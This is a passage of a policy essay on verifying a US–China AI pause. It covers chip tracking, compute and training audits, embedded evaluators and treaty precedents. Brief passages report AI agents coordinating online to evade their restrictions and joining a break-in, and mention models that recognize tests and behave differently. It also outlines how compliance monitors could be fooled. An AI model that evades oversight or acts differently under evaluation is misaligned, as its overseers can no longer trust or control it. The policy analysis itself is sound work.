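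Companies could also break a pause that their governments wanted to keep. Suppose a Chinese developer secretly trained a larger model and American inspectors noticed. In Gan's game, this discovery restarts the race. But Beijing might not have known about the project and might be willing to shut it down. The incident channel would give Beijing a chance to do that before American companies resumed, though each week of explanation would use up part of the response window. A company has more reason to take this risk than its government does, because it would keep much of the profit from a breakthrough while everyone shared the danger.

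A company obeying the rules would have good reason to report a domestic competitor that wasn't. It would also have reason to exaggerate evidence of foreign cheating, since a restart would let it sell better models. Washington would therefore need its own technical staff to judge such claims.

Competition for customers would shorten the pause, because companies would still need more chips to serve a growing number of users. A government that decided to cheat could use those chips for research. Companies would more readily accept a pause that let them expand their services freely, but such a pause would leave each government less time to catch the other breaking it.

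## Checking compliance without exposing company secrets

In Gan's game, a one-in-three chance of catching a cheat in time is enough to sustain a pause. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, thinks the real chance is close to zero. In September 2026 he told Fox News that the United States was able to check Soviet promises about nuclear weapons but can't check Chinese promises about AI. "In this case, we don't have trust and we can't verify," he said, according to Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026).

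Four months earlier, Sacks had praised the 2024 understanding that humans should control nuclear weapons, as Fox Business' *Ex-White House 'AI czar' says US, China could find AI common ground* reported. Neither government can check that promise either, but it may still be worth having because neither has much to gain from breaking it. Verification matters more when a government would gain from cheating, so Sacks's objection is much stronger for some commitments than for others.

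### Warnings and weapons

The objection applies only weakly to a duty to report incidents. If Chinese AI agents shut down an American hospital, the hospital would know about the shutdown even if Beijing didn't report it. An accident confined to a Chinese laboratory could remain secret, but hiding it would not help China overtake its competitors.

The incident channel lacks reporting rules and definitions. Technology consultant Paul Triolo said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that its survival would also depend on how well it protected sensitive information. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reported that the channel was not yet working in mid-November and that senior officials were still contacting each other directly.

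Sacks's argument is stronger for military rules. The understanding Bessent described after Shenzhen concerns decisions inside command posts. An inspector who watched an officer approve a strike during an exercise could not know whether the software would wait for approval in a war. Governments could instead restrict the military data used to train models, but small models are often good enough for narrow military tasks, and methods for monitoring thousands of chips would miss these models.

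Promises about future use are also hard to believe because circumstances change. Patell and Guest (2026) ask in *Demonstrating Restraint* how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. A government that AI had made far stronger might no longer care about the penalties for breaking its word, and new leaders might have different aims. The same doubts apply to Chinese promises.

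### Four questions for inspectors

A limit on training runs is easier to check, because a large run occupies thousands of expensive chips for months. The most detailed plan comes from Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, most of them researchers at the RAND think tank. Companies would declare their large data centers and what they used them for. Inspectors would then have to answer four questions:

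- Did the declared work happen as the company described it?
- Did that work follow the rules?
- Did the same machines do anything else?
- Are there other machines that nobody declared?

A cheat will exploit whichever question inspectors are worst at answering, so Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification, each of which could eventually address all four questions. Three are technical: security features inside AI chips, taps on the cables between them, and sensors such as power meters. The other three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. The human layers could start soon, but Baker and colleagues expect that cheats could get around the technical ones until researchers make substantial progress.

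Combining weak methods can raise the chance of catching a breakout. If three methods each had a 12 percent chance, and their failures were unrelated, the combined chance would be 1 − 0.88³, or about 32 percent, which is the minimum in Gan's game. In practice their failures would be related, since a government careful enough to hide a project from satellites would also choose its staff carefully.

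| Method | What it can detect | What it misses | Status in late 2026 | What it could reveal about a company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declared data centers, with inspections | False statements about known sites | Undeclared sites | Feasible now, but no US–China arrangement | Location, size and power supply |
| Counting chips | Chips missing from a declared total | Older chips with unknown owners | Partial counts from public sources | Purchases and expansion plans |
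| Monitoring what chips run | Large undeclared jobs at known sites | Small jobs | Research and limited pilots | Timing and size of training runs, or more if the monitor is insecure |
| Auditing training records | False accounts of how a developer made a model | Models trained elsewhere | Research methods | Weights, code and data, unless a sealed computer does the audit |
| Embedded evaluators | Broken safety commitments and concealed incidents | Whatever they lack the time or permission to see | In place at Anthropic | Research plans and methods |
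| Whistleblowers | Secret projects with many participants | Small, loyal teams | Long-standing practice in other fields | Whatever the employee knows |
| National intelligence | Hidden sites and secret orders | Hard to know | In use | Potentially anything |

### Finding the chips

Declaring a data center reveals little that is secret, since large data centers are visible from space. The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapons bases were. Inspectors could also start visiting data centers before any new technology is developed, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). The most demanding audits, which combine surprise visits with hardware tests and constant checks for deception, are not yet feasible.

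Counting chips is harder. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses Epoch AI's estimate that the world has 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them and attributed another 1.1 million to China without naming owners, but it located the buildings that house only 15 percent of the total. Epoch looked only for large sites and used only public sources, so governments could find more, though they would need to find far more to reach the 98.5 percent expected under Plan A.

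New chips are easier to track because few companies can make them. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC produces almost all of the most advanced ones, three companies make the fast memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines needed to print them. Inspectors could track each chip from the factory to the data center. To track Huawei's chips, they would also need access to factories in China.

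Satellites reliably pick out data centers that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. A hidden site of that size, with its chips running at 40 percent of their top speed, would perform about 3.5 × 10²³ operations a day. It would pass the limit of 10²⁴ operations in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty in three days, but would need more than nine months to reach 10²⁶, a total that most of Anthropic's 2026 models stayed below. Chip counting can therefore support a limit near today's frontier far better than a very low one. This advantage will shrink as better algorithms let developers do more with fewer chips.

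### Checking what the chips do

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they can compare a data center's electricity use with the work its owner declares, but the comparison is only approximate. With a 10 percent margin of error, the same 10,000 chips could do nine days of undeclared work every three months, enough for a run about three times the draft treaty's limit.

Security features inside the chips could check compliance more exactly. A chip that starts only with approved software could sign a record of every job it runs, and the owner could not alter the record without leaving evidence. But hackers have often broken such features. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in its own and a competitor's versions in 2024. A hardware flaw may be impossible to repair, and Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing four million H100s would cost $120 billion. The US and China would also have to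 trust each other's chipmakers.

Separate monitoring devices avoid some of these problems because both governments could help design them and take sample devices apart. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes monitoring the link between a data center and the outside world without relying on a processor that both sides trust. The method gives inspectors raw evidence of what the chips did, but they would still have to work out whether the activity was legal.

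To audit training records, inspectors would take the data, the code and saved versions of a model from different stages of training, then rerun random segments to see whether they got the same results. If a company had falsified a share f of the segments, the chance of catching it with n checks would be

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

If 5 percent of the segments were false, rerunning 45 chosen at random would give a 90 percent chance of catching at least one false segment. This assumes that a rerun always exposes a false segment, but researchers have shown that some forgeries can pass, and tests against forgery are still incomplete.

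An audit like this uses nearly everything a developer wants to keep secret. Baker and colleagues suggest doing it in a room that both sides guard. The inspectors would supply and operate the computers, so they could trust the results. The company would control the doors and cables, so it could make sure only the agreed results left. Britain's AI Security Institute has already tried confidential safety tests with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined, using security features in existing chips. That pilot involved a cooperative company and a friendly government, so it provides little evidence of how the technology would hold up against a hostile government.

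### Evaluators inside the companies

Amodei considers embedded evaluators the key to verifying any promise to slow down. These are outsiders with much the same access as employees. In October Anthropic gave six researchers from METR laptops, desks and access to internal tools, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Anthropic's staff may talk to the researchers as they would to colleagues, except about customer data, legal advice and the details of model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can demand cuts in a few predefined categories. METR may say publicly whether it thinks those cuts were justified.

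METR also has its own precautions, including six confidentiality levels and training in which new staff practice deflecting sensitive questions (METR, 2026). Only the researchers evaluating an unreleased model may see its answers.

Independent researchers working inside a company can notice things a power meter would not show, such as a safety test that managers dropped to meet a deadline, but there are few of them. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs notes that large banks have teams of resident examiners and argues that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." A group that small would be more useful for checking one specific promise, such as a delay in training, than for vouching for the whole company.

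The evaluators' independence is also in dispute. Sacks says METR is "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff," according to The Tribune's *If they can't do it, step aside*. Anthropic will pay its other embedded evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, for its work, and the two companies have a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that a group of evaluators has argued against such ties in an open letter.

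OpenAI has promised to admit evaluators too, but it recently fired three employees, saying they had mishandled sensitive information. According to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of them believe they were really fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Either way, other employees may now be more careful about what they tell an evaluator.

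Evaluators also need a precise commitment to check. In the White House Accord, the American signers say only that they "believe each company should implement" several layers of controls and audits. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former government negotiator complains that nobody can break a commitment worded like that.

Under a US–China agreement, Beijing would probably want American companies to be evaluated by people those companies had not chosen, and Washington would want the same for Chinese companies. The current arrangement could still help start negotiations. Before the September summit, Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to Chinese state media, wrote that substantive talks could begin only after the United States had shown that safety rules worked on its own companies.

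### Whistleblowers and spies

Large AI projects are hard to keep secret because so many people work on them. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 to its first Gemini models. If each of 300 people independently had a 0.5 percent chance of reporting a violation, there would be a 78 percent chance that at least one would report it. With 30 people, the chance would be only 14 percent. As AI takes over more of the research, secret projects will need fewer people, and relying on insiders to report violations will become less effective.

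Rewards and protection would encourage people to report violations. The American financial regulator, the SEC, pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010. A Chinese engineer who reported a state project to foreign inspectors would risk far more than a job, so an agreement might have to offer asylum to the engineer and their family.

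Spying doesn't require the suspected country's permission, and both governments already do it. Cold War treaties even barred each side from interfering with the satellites and other technical means the other used to check compliance. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, has also often learned of violations from national intelligence services. But a company can't negotiate what a foreign spy may look at, and an agency that breaks into its network to check compliance with a training limit could also steal the model.

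### Limits on research

Sacks's objection is much harder to answer for a ban on research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study which found that developers could have worked out about half of the new methods behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek's V3 with fewer than eight H100s, or around 10²¹ operations. That is a tenth of the draft treaty's reporting threshold. No known method could reliably find every cluster that small.

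Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers eventually need more chips to test them. Inspectors could review the code for every big training run and ask where any new method came from. A secret laboratory might still make discoveries, but it would have trouble using them in a monitored data center.

Scher lists 28 possible ways to check compliance with a research ban, including sting operations, search warrants and software that reads all of a company's research code. There is a precedent for resident auditors, since the American nuclear regulator has stationed inspectors at every nuclear power plant since 1978. A legal ban would probably also deter most people from doing the research. Scher guesses that frontier research would fall to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative and is unsure how well governments could verify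 a ban. Verification would be hardest if a hidden data center ran AI that could do research by itself, because there might be hardly any researchers to interview.

### Why openness can sink an agreement

Better inspections do not always make an agreement easier to reach. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that inspections must reveal enough to reassure a rival without revealing so much that the rival gains an advantage. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that would have exposed its military weaknesses. Limits on battleships worked better because spies could check them from outside. Saddam Hussein obstructed inspectors even when Iraq had no banned weapons to hide, because he feared that the United States would use what they learned to overthrow him.

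In their model, a country that is not under inspection will keep an agreement if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ λG − k.

Here λ is the chance that a secret weapons effort succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the rival detects an effort that has not yet succeeded. S is the reward for compliance that a cheat would lose, G is the gain from success, and k is the cost of trying. (This version ignores the lower value of future rewards.)

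Suppose λ is 0.1, G is 6 and k is 0.1. If S is 2, a detection chance of 17 percent is enough. Inspections raise that chance, but they can also shrink S, because a rival that has learned valuable secrets has less reason to preserve the agreement. If S fell to 1, the required detection chance would rise to 44 percent. If it fell below 0.5, even certain detection would not be enough.

Outsiders can count large data centers, as they could count battleships, but companies want to keep their training methods secret, much as Britain wanted to hide its weaknesses. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their draft treaty could leak sensitive information, because inspectors would at first need continuing physical access to the chips. The harm from a leak would depend on which information got out.

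Model weights are the most valuable secret, but they are the easiest to protect during an inspection. A sealed computer can load them, run an agreed test and report only whether the model passed. A trillion-parameter model takes up about a terabyte at one byte per parameter, while a thousand pass-or-fail results fit into 125 bytes, so guards could make sure that nothing the size of a model left the room. Chinese developers that publish their weights have less to lose from a leak than Anthropic or OpenAI.

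Algorithms are harder to protect because a good training method may fit on a page, and an inspector could remember it. Anthropic does not share its model architecture even with METR. Scher suggests having AI read a company's code and alert human inspectors only to possible violations. Both governments would then have to trust that AI, and a skilled programmer might fool it. If American methods are better, a leak would also shrink the lead over China that a joint limit was supposed to preserve.

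Inspectors could usually do without customer data, most of which doesn't belong to the AI companies. To check a training limit, they need to know how much computing went into serving customers, but they don't have to read the conversations. To check a rule against helping with cyberattacks, however, someone would have to examine what users asked and what the model answered. An American hospital might drop a model if Chinese inspectors could read the hospital's files. Each government could do these checks domestically and exchange only totals, but that would give the other government less assurance.

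### How chemical inspectors protect trade secrets

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, shows that international inspectors can enter private companies' sites without taking the companies' secrets. Many ordinary chemicals can also be used to make weapons, so the treaty covers commercial plants as well as arsenals. Companies that handle more than a set amount of a listed chemical report it to their government, which informs the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW).

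The OPCW usually gives two to five days' notice of a routine visit. Government escorts accompany the inspectors, who hear a briefing from the managers, tour the plant, check records and sometimes take samples. They may also interview staff. They want to know whether the plant makes what the company declared and whether anyone has diverted chemicals to weapons. In the United States, they need a warrant if the owner refuses to let them in.

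The treaty also lets any member demand a short-notice "challenge inspection" of any site in another member country, which has no right to refuse. No member has ever used this power, according to Scher. Because such a visit could reach places unconnected with chemical weapons, the treaty sets out rules for "managed access." The host may remove confidential papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may also have inspectors choose a random sample of rooms instead of searching every room. If the host keeps inspectors out of an area, it must try to show in another way that nothing illegal is happening there.

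Suppose a company has a secret process for making a pesticide. It can cover the control panel that shows temperatures and pressures and still let inspectors take a sample from the reactor. Their instruments can compare the sample with a list of banned substances and show only whether any of them match. The inspectors learn whether the plant has made nerve gas but not how it makes the pesticide.

The main American industry group, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, helped negotiators work out these rules, and companies hosted trial inspections before the treaty was finished. When the Senate debated ratification in 1997, opponents warned of industrial espionage and unconstitutional searches. The association supported the treaty because its members did not want the public to associate them with poison gas and thought the rules protected their secrets. They also stood to lose money if the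 United States did not join, because the treaty would restrict trade in some chemicals with countries that stayed out. The association estimated that American companies could lose up to $600 million a year in exports.

The treaty has not stopped every hidden program. In September 2017 the OPCW confirmed that Russia had destroyed its declared stockpile. Six months later, attackers in England used a Novichok nerve agent, a type developed in the Soviet Union, against a former Russian spy. Britain blamed Russia, which denied responsibility. Inspectors had checked the tons of weapons that Russia declared, but a small undeclared amount is much harder to find.

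### What does not carry over to software

No existing test can identify an illegal AI model the way a chemist can identify a nerve agent, which is illegal whoever made it. The same chips and much of the same code can be used to serve customers, improve safety or train a forbidden model. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) describe the general problem that governments want to limit a technology's military uses without giving up its civilian ones. Tests of dangerous abilities are the closest substitute, but some models recognize tests and may behave differently during them.

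Covering equipment also protects a chemical company better than it would protect an AI developer. A competitor that learned a secret process would still have to build a plant, whereas stolen model weights work on any suitable computer. AI rules would also need to change more often as algorithms improve.

The commercial incentives differ even more. The convention banned a product that American chemical companies didn't sell and barely affected their normal business, whereas a cap on AI would restrict what Anthropic and OpenAI are trying to build. A deal between only the United States and China would also lack the threat of lost exports, unless the two agreed to restrict trade with all other countries.

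*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a recent paper by American and Chinese researchers, argues that verification could widen the range of risks on which the two countries can cooperate. Each government could begin with a trial inspection of one volunteer company at home, while experts from the other country watched the procedure without seeing the company's data. Developers would learn what an inspection exposed before they had to accept a limit on their work.

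## The national-security case against a deal and the replies

Some opponents would reject a deal with China even if inspectors could check it. They believe the country that leads in AI gains lasting military and economic power, so slowing down is dangerous in itself. They also expect China to cheat on any agreement it signs, and to use the talks to pick up American know-how and get Washington to relax its pressure.

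Critics of a deal disagree about how much contact with China is acceptable. Nathan Picarsic of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish Washington think tank, told Fox News that no AI deal with China made sense. The conservative Heritage Foundation accepts talks but warns against concessions. The dispute crosses party lines. When Semafor collected senators' views in May 2026, the Republican James Lankford and the Democrat Andy Kim were open to talks, while the Democrat Richard Blumenthal thought talks would probably involve theft of intellectual property.

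### Whether leading means winning

Trump has repeatedly said that the nation that leads in AI "wins," according to the Associated Press. Bessent thinks a Chinese lead would be a grave danger, and Amodei agrees. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) quotes Amodei's fear that Chinese projects could "militarily dominate democracies," for example with AI-driven drones.

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) gives the fullest version of the argument. It holds that an early advantage in chips keeps growing because it leads to better algorithms and to models that help build their successors. A government could put a new model's military abilities to use within weeks, and the same model would speed up research on chips, biotechnology and materials. The model could also help an authoritarian government watch and punish people with fewer human enforcers.

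Anthropic's example is its own Mythos Preview, which finds software flaws and combines them into attacks. With access to it, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security flaws in a month than in all of 2025. If a Chinese company had built such a model first, Beijing could have used it against American infrastructure before anyone in the United States had an equally good tool for finding the flaws.

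Bauschard replies that a lead matters only when it gives one country an ability that the other can't counter. A higher model ranking doesn't do that by itself. Drones also require minerals, factories, engineers and trained military units, and a country with better models can still be behind in some of these.

Whether a lead of months is decisive therefore depends on how quickly a country can use a new ability. Suppose the United States is six months ahead and needs one month to turn a new model into a cyber weapon. It then has about five months in which China can't match it. If it instead needs five years to design and build an aircraft with the model's help, Chinese engineers will have an equally good model for most of that time. A short lead is worth much more in hacking than in anything that has to be manufactured. The advantage from hacking can also outlast the lead, because hackers who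 get into a power grid can leave themselves a way back in.

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, but this monopoly did not give it lasting control over the Soviet Union. However, its arsenal was small at first, and AI may improve much faster than nuclear weapons did. If AI sharply accelerates its own development, even a six-month lead could be decisive.

A larger lead would be more useful, but it would also give Beijing more reason to attack American AI projects before the lead became permanent.

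People also mean different things by winning. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, says it could mean owning the open-weight model that everyone else builds on or reaching superintelligence first. China is already ahead on open-weight models, since people downloaded Alibaba's Qwen three billion times in six months. Anthropic expects the contest to continue with no finish line. If it is right, the United States would lose some advantage from a delay of a few months, but the delay would not settle the outcome.

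If the US and China are racing to build superintelligence, the winner will also have to control it. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI's agents took over a disused German wiki and posted about 18,000 messages sharing ways around their restrictions. Nearly 700 agents later took part in the Hugging Face break-in. A longer lead over China would not have prevented either incident. *U.S.-China AI Security Talks Need Shared Rules Not Grievances* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy in Focus, points out that neither involved a Chinese model, laboratory or engineer.

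Anthropic replies that a lead makes it easier for companies and governments to be cautious. This is a good argument for having a lead, but the leader has to slow down somewhat to get that benefit.

The argument that America must protect its lead is strongest against the United States slowing down alone. "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," Bessent said on September 8, as quoted by the Center for American Progress. If both countries kept to a joint pause, America would stay ahead. People who want to stretch the lead to two years would still object, because a pause would stop it from growing. For most other opponents, the main question is whether China would keep its word.

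### The case that China would cheat

Gordon Chang, a critic of the Chinese government, made an early version of this argument after Biden and Xi met at Woodside. He wrote for the Gatestone Institute that no major power would let foreigners read millions of lines of its military code or stay on site to check every update. Chang agreed that machines should never launch nuclear weapons, but he opposed an agreement to ban this because the United States might also give up AI for aiming conventional weapons.

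The 2024 Lima statement covered only nuclear weapons, so it did not have that drawback. The understanding Bessent described after Shenzhen also covers conventional operations, which makes Chang's worry more relevant now.

In Force Distance Times' *Cooperate or Compete?* (2024), two fellows of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies predict a cycle in which China helps write an agreement that makes American companies less competitive, breaks it, and then asks for more concessions in return for obeying. The Washington Examiner's *No to an AI armistice with China* adds that Beijing began breaking up American intelligence networks in China about 15 years ago, which would make a secret program harder to detect.

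*AI Dialogue with China*, a paper from the free-market think tank R Street Institute, describes two ways treaties have failed. A 1922 treaty had limited battleships for about a decade when Japan announced in 1934 that it was leaving, and by then the other countries had planned their navies around the limits. The Soviet Union stayed in the 1972 ban on biological weapons while secretly building one of the largest bioweapons programs in history.

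Inspections can't stop a country from openly withdrawing from an agreement, but an open withdrawal at least alerts its rivals. The biological weapons ban had no inspections, so it is weak evidence about an agreement that includes them. R Street objects that AI has no equivalent of a battleship's tonnage. That is largely true of research, but inspectors can count chips and watch for large training runs.

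### The 2015 pledge against commercial hacking

On September 25, 2015, Presidents Barack Obama and Xi promised that neither government would carry out or knowingly support the cyber theft of trade secrets to help its companies compete. The pledge did not cover ordinary spying. *China's Compliance with Certain Commitments on Intellectual Property* (Morrison, 2019), a Congressional Research Service memo, describes the twice-yearly meetings and hotline set up alongside it. There were no inspections, and the American government published no statistics on compliance.

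The best numbers come from the security company FireEye. FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016) covers 72 groups that the company suspected of working from China or for Chinese interests. From early 2013 to mid-2016 it found 262 successful break-ins, 182 of them in the United States. Dark Reading's *China Still Successfully Hacking US, But Less* gives the figures for three months:

| Month | Successful break-ins |
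|---|---|
| April 2014 | more than 70 |
| July 2015, two months before the pledge | 40 |
| May 2016, eight months after it | fewer than 5 |

*Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (Reuters, June 2016) reported that China appeared to be keeping its promise. But almost half of the fall in cyber-espionage between April 2014 and May 2016 had happened by July 2015, before China made the promise. FireEye gives several other reasons for the fall. Xi was bringing military hackers under central control and cracking down on officials who used state resources for themselves. Security companies had exposed Chinese operations in 2013, and in May 2014 the United States charged five Chinese officers with hacking.

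The threat of sanctions probably helped too. Shortly before Xi's visit, news outlets reported that Obama was preparing sanctions over cyber theft, and China sent a high-level delegation to Washington for four days of talks.

Some hacking of companies continued. Between September 2015 and June 2016, FireEye saw 13 groups break into corporate networks in the United States, Europe and Japan. One collected files on navigation software from an American technology company. Such software has both military and commercial uses, so FireEye could not always tell whether a theft like this was ordinary spying or a breach of the 2015 pledge. Lohn likewise told a congressional commission that it was unclear whether the pledge covered cases such as the theft of Equifax's data on about half of all Americans.

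The improvement did not last. Chinese hackers started coming back in 2017 and were "back in full force" throughout 2018, an executive at the security company CrowdStrike told Insurance Journal (2019). In November 2018 Rob Joyce of the National Security Agency said that China was "well beyond the bounds" of the agreement, according to The Washington Times (2018). Three months earlier, another American intelligence official had said that the volume of hacking was still significantly lower than before the agreement. Both officials could be right, since China may have broken the agreement while still hacking less than it used to.

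The return is often blamed on Trump's trade war, but that began in 2018, a year after CrowdStrike saw the hackers coming back.

Even so, the pledge was probably worth making. The United States gave up little for it, so a year or two of less theft was a gain even if the pledge caused only part of the drop. An AI pause that China kept for two years and then broke could be much worse for the United States, because American companies would have stopped work in return.

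### The 2020 purchase targets

In January 2020 China signed a trade deal with the first Trump administration. China promised to buy at least $200 billion more American goods and services over 2020 and 2021 than at its 2017 rate, for a total target of about $502 billion.

Chad Bown, an economist at the Peterson Institute for International Economics, tracked the purchases month by month in official trade statistics. China bought about $289 billion, or 57 percent of the target. Two years of purchases at the 2017 level would have totaled about $302 billion, so in effect China bought none of the extra $200 billion.

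The shortfall was only partly China's choice. The pandemic stopped most travel and study abroad, which count as American exports, and Boeing had trouble delivering aircraft. Bown also considered the targets unrealistic from the start. China reached 83 percent of the target for farm products but only 37 percent for energy.

Both governments publish trade figures, so it was easy to check whether China was meeting the targets. The deal allowed Washington to respond with tariffs, but the Biden administration, which took office in 2021, did not impose new ones over the shortfall. Even good monitoring is of little use if the other government does not act on the results.

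Newer purchase promises may be going the same way. *Xi Comes to Washington* (Harding 2026), a Heritage paper from September, reports that Chinese soybean purchases promised in May had only just picked up. The Boeing aircraft sale was reportedly falling apart because China feared depending on American maintenance that Washington could later restrict.

### Promises that are easier to check

China's older promise not to make foreign companies hand over technology in return for market access was the easiest to break. Beijing made it at least eight times from 2010 to 2016, according to Morrison. Officials could still apply pressure without writing anything down, and the companies were afraid to complain.

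| Promise | How outsiders could check it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| No forced technology transfer, 2010–2016 | Complaints from companies that feared retaliation | American trade officials still found the practice in 2018 |
| No commercial cyber theft, 2015 | Security companies' counts, often with no clear motive | Hacking fell, then returned by 2018 |
| Extra purchases, 2020–2021 | Official trade statistics | China bought 57 percent of the target |

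These cases are good evidence that Beijing breaks promises when it expects little punishment. They are weaker evidence about a limit on training runs. Whether China had kept the cyber pledge depended on why a hacker took a file, whereas inspectors checking a training limit would only have to measure how much computing a company had used.

The United States would also find it easier to respond to a broken AI pause than to China's missed purchases. New tariffs would have raised prices for American importers, which gave Washington a reason not to respond. If China broke a pause, the United States would let its own companies resume work, which many of them would want to do anyway. This makes the threat more believable, though China would also gain far more from a secret advance in AI than it saved by not buying soybeans.

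CNAS (2026) calls Beijing's record on the 2015 deal a "cause for vigilance," but still favors diplomacy. An AI agreement designed with that record in mind would limit things that inspectors can count and specify in advance the response to a breach.

### Know-how that talks could pass to China

The Foundation for Defense of Democracies cites the American nuclear company Westinghouse as an example of the danger of cooperating on technology. Under a 2006 agreement, China put Westinghouse's AP1000 reactor at the center of its nuclear program. Over the next decade, organizations tied to the Chinese government stole technical data from the company, and by 2020 China had a state-owned competitor.

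That agreement was about selling reactors to China, so Westinghouse had to bring its technology there. A safety dialogue wouldn't require OpenAI to do the same. But Chang told Fox News that companies would take a government agreement as a sign that working with China was safe, and that technology would then start to flow there. Export controls would still apply to chips, and Anthropic and OpenAI already restrict access to their models in China, so the risk is greater for companies and researchers without such rules.

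How much a dialogue would give away depends on its subject. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, sort the dangers into four kinds. Joint safety work could make AI more capable everywhere, help the rival more than the leader, expose secrets about other technologies, or give a rival the chance to plant a hidden flaw. They then look for these dangers in four areas of research:

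| Area | Main danger | Safer way to cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| Ways to verify claims about AI | Exposing chip designs, or a hidden flaw that lets a country fake compliance | Develop the tools in public and pay people to find flaws |
| Shared rules and definitions | Countries may push rules that favor their own companies | Write down what both already know |
| Shared computers and software | A rival may use them to build more capable AI | Share only testing software |
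| Tests of AI models | Revealing weapons secrets or ways to get more out of a model | Work on how reliable tests are |

Bucknall and colleagues judge the first two areas less risky than the others. They base this on reasoning rather than experiments, and they do not compare the benefits. The new channel lacks a common definition of an AI incident. Agreeing on one would fall in the second area and would not show a Chinese developer how to build a better model.

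This kind of sharing has a Cold War precedent. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorized nuclear detonations. Both countries were safer if neither had an accident, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets.

Other safety methods, such as the training on human feedback described earlier, also make a model more capable. Some testing techniques can do this too, because a tester looking for dangerous abilities has to get the best possible performance out of a model. For example, telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its results on many tasks, and some developers now build that instruction into their products. A newer technique of this kind would be valuable to a competitor.

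This complicates proposals to start talks with testing. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) recommends beginning with how to test models for extreme risks, the area where both countries most need better methods. But officials would have to withhold such techniques and the test questions.

A method that adds no new abilities to a model can still help a competitor commercially. If American researchers showed Chinese developers how to make their models more dependable, more American companies might buy Chinese models. That would hurt American developers, but the United States might accept it because many American companies already use Chinese models.

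The United States would also learn from talks. Former officials told Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, that talks give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. China now produces a good deal of its own safety research. The monthly number of Chinese papers on frontier AI safety rose by about 60 percent between June 2025 and April 2026, according to The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026).

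Refusing official talks would not stop most of the exchange of ideas. Bucknall and colleagues note that American and Chinese researchers work together more than researchers from any other pair of countries.

### Talks as a reason to relax pressure

Opponents also fear that Washington will avoid actions that might end a dialogue it wants to keep. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies expected Beijing to offer supposed cooperation on safety in exchange for American technology and data. Harding wants Trump not to give up lasting advantages for temporary diplomatic gains.

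Harding gives two examples from outside AI. The White House was still holding up a weapons package for Taiwan worth more than $14 billion, after Trump had called such sales "a very good negotiating chip." Washington also lifted some Hong Kong sanctions a few weeks after China released an imprisoned pastor. Neither proves that a trade took place, but it is reasonable to worry that the administration would bargain the same way over AI.

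The record on AI is more reassuring so far. Washington tightened its chip rules three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, and the meeting went ahead. But the dialogue is part of the trade talks, and Bessent leads both, which makes it harder to separate safety from tariffs and chips. R Street thinks the Treasury should not be setting technical standards for AI.

McGuire makes the most careful version of this argument in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*. McGuire, who led US–China AI policy on Biden's National Security Council, supports a dialogue limited to safety but wants much tighter export controls alongside it. McGuire thinks Beijing won't accept real limits while it believes it can catch up. If the American lead grew from eight months to 18 or 24, McGuire argues, China would have more reason to want limits on American AI and would be afraid to cheat.

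The 2015 pledge gives this view some support, since China made it under the threat of sanctions. It is less clear that pressure would make China keep an agreement for long. McGuire says that Chinese military strategists blame arms control for weakening the Soviet Union. Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* recounts raising the Soviet example in Beijing, where a Chinese counterpart answered, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union." Officials who think this way may see an offer made from a position of overwhelming strength as a trap.

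Picarsic has nearly the opposite complaint, that the United States has no leverage because its companies would trade it away for access to the Chinese market. That is truer of a chipmaker hoping to sell to China than of Anthropic or OpenAI.

### Self-interest in place of trust

The Center for American Progress argues that neither government has to trust the other. The Chinese Communist Party wants to stay in power, and an AI system that caused chaos across the country would threaten its rule. The center thinks Beijing probably sees the greatest danger in an American company rushing out a model under pressure from investors. If so, China has a selfish reason to find out how the United States controls its companies.

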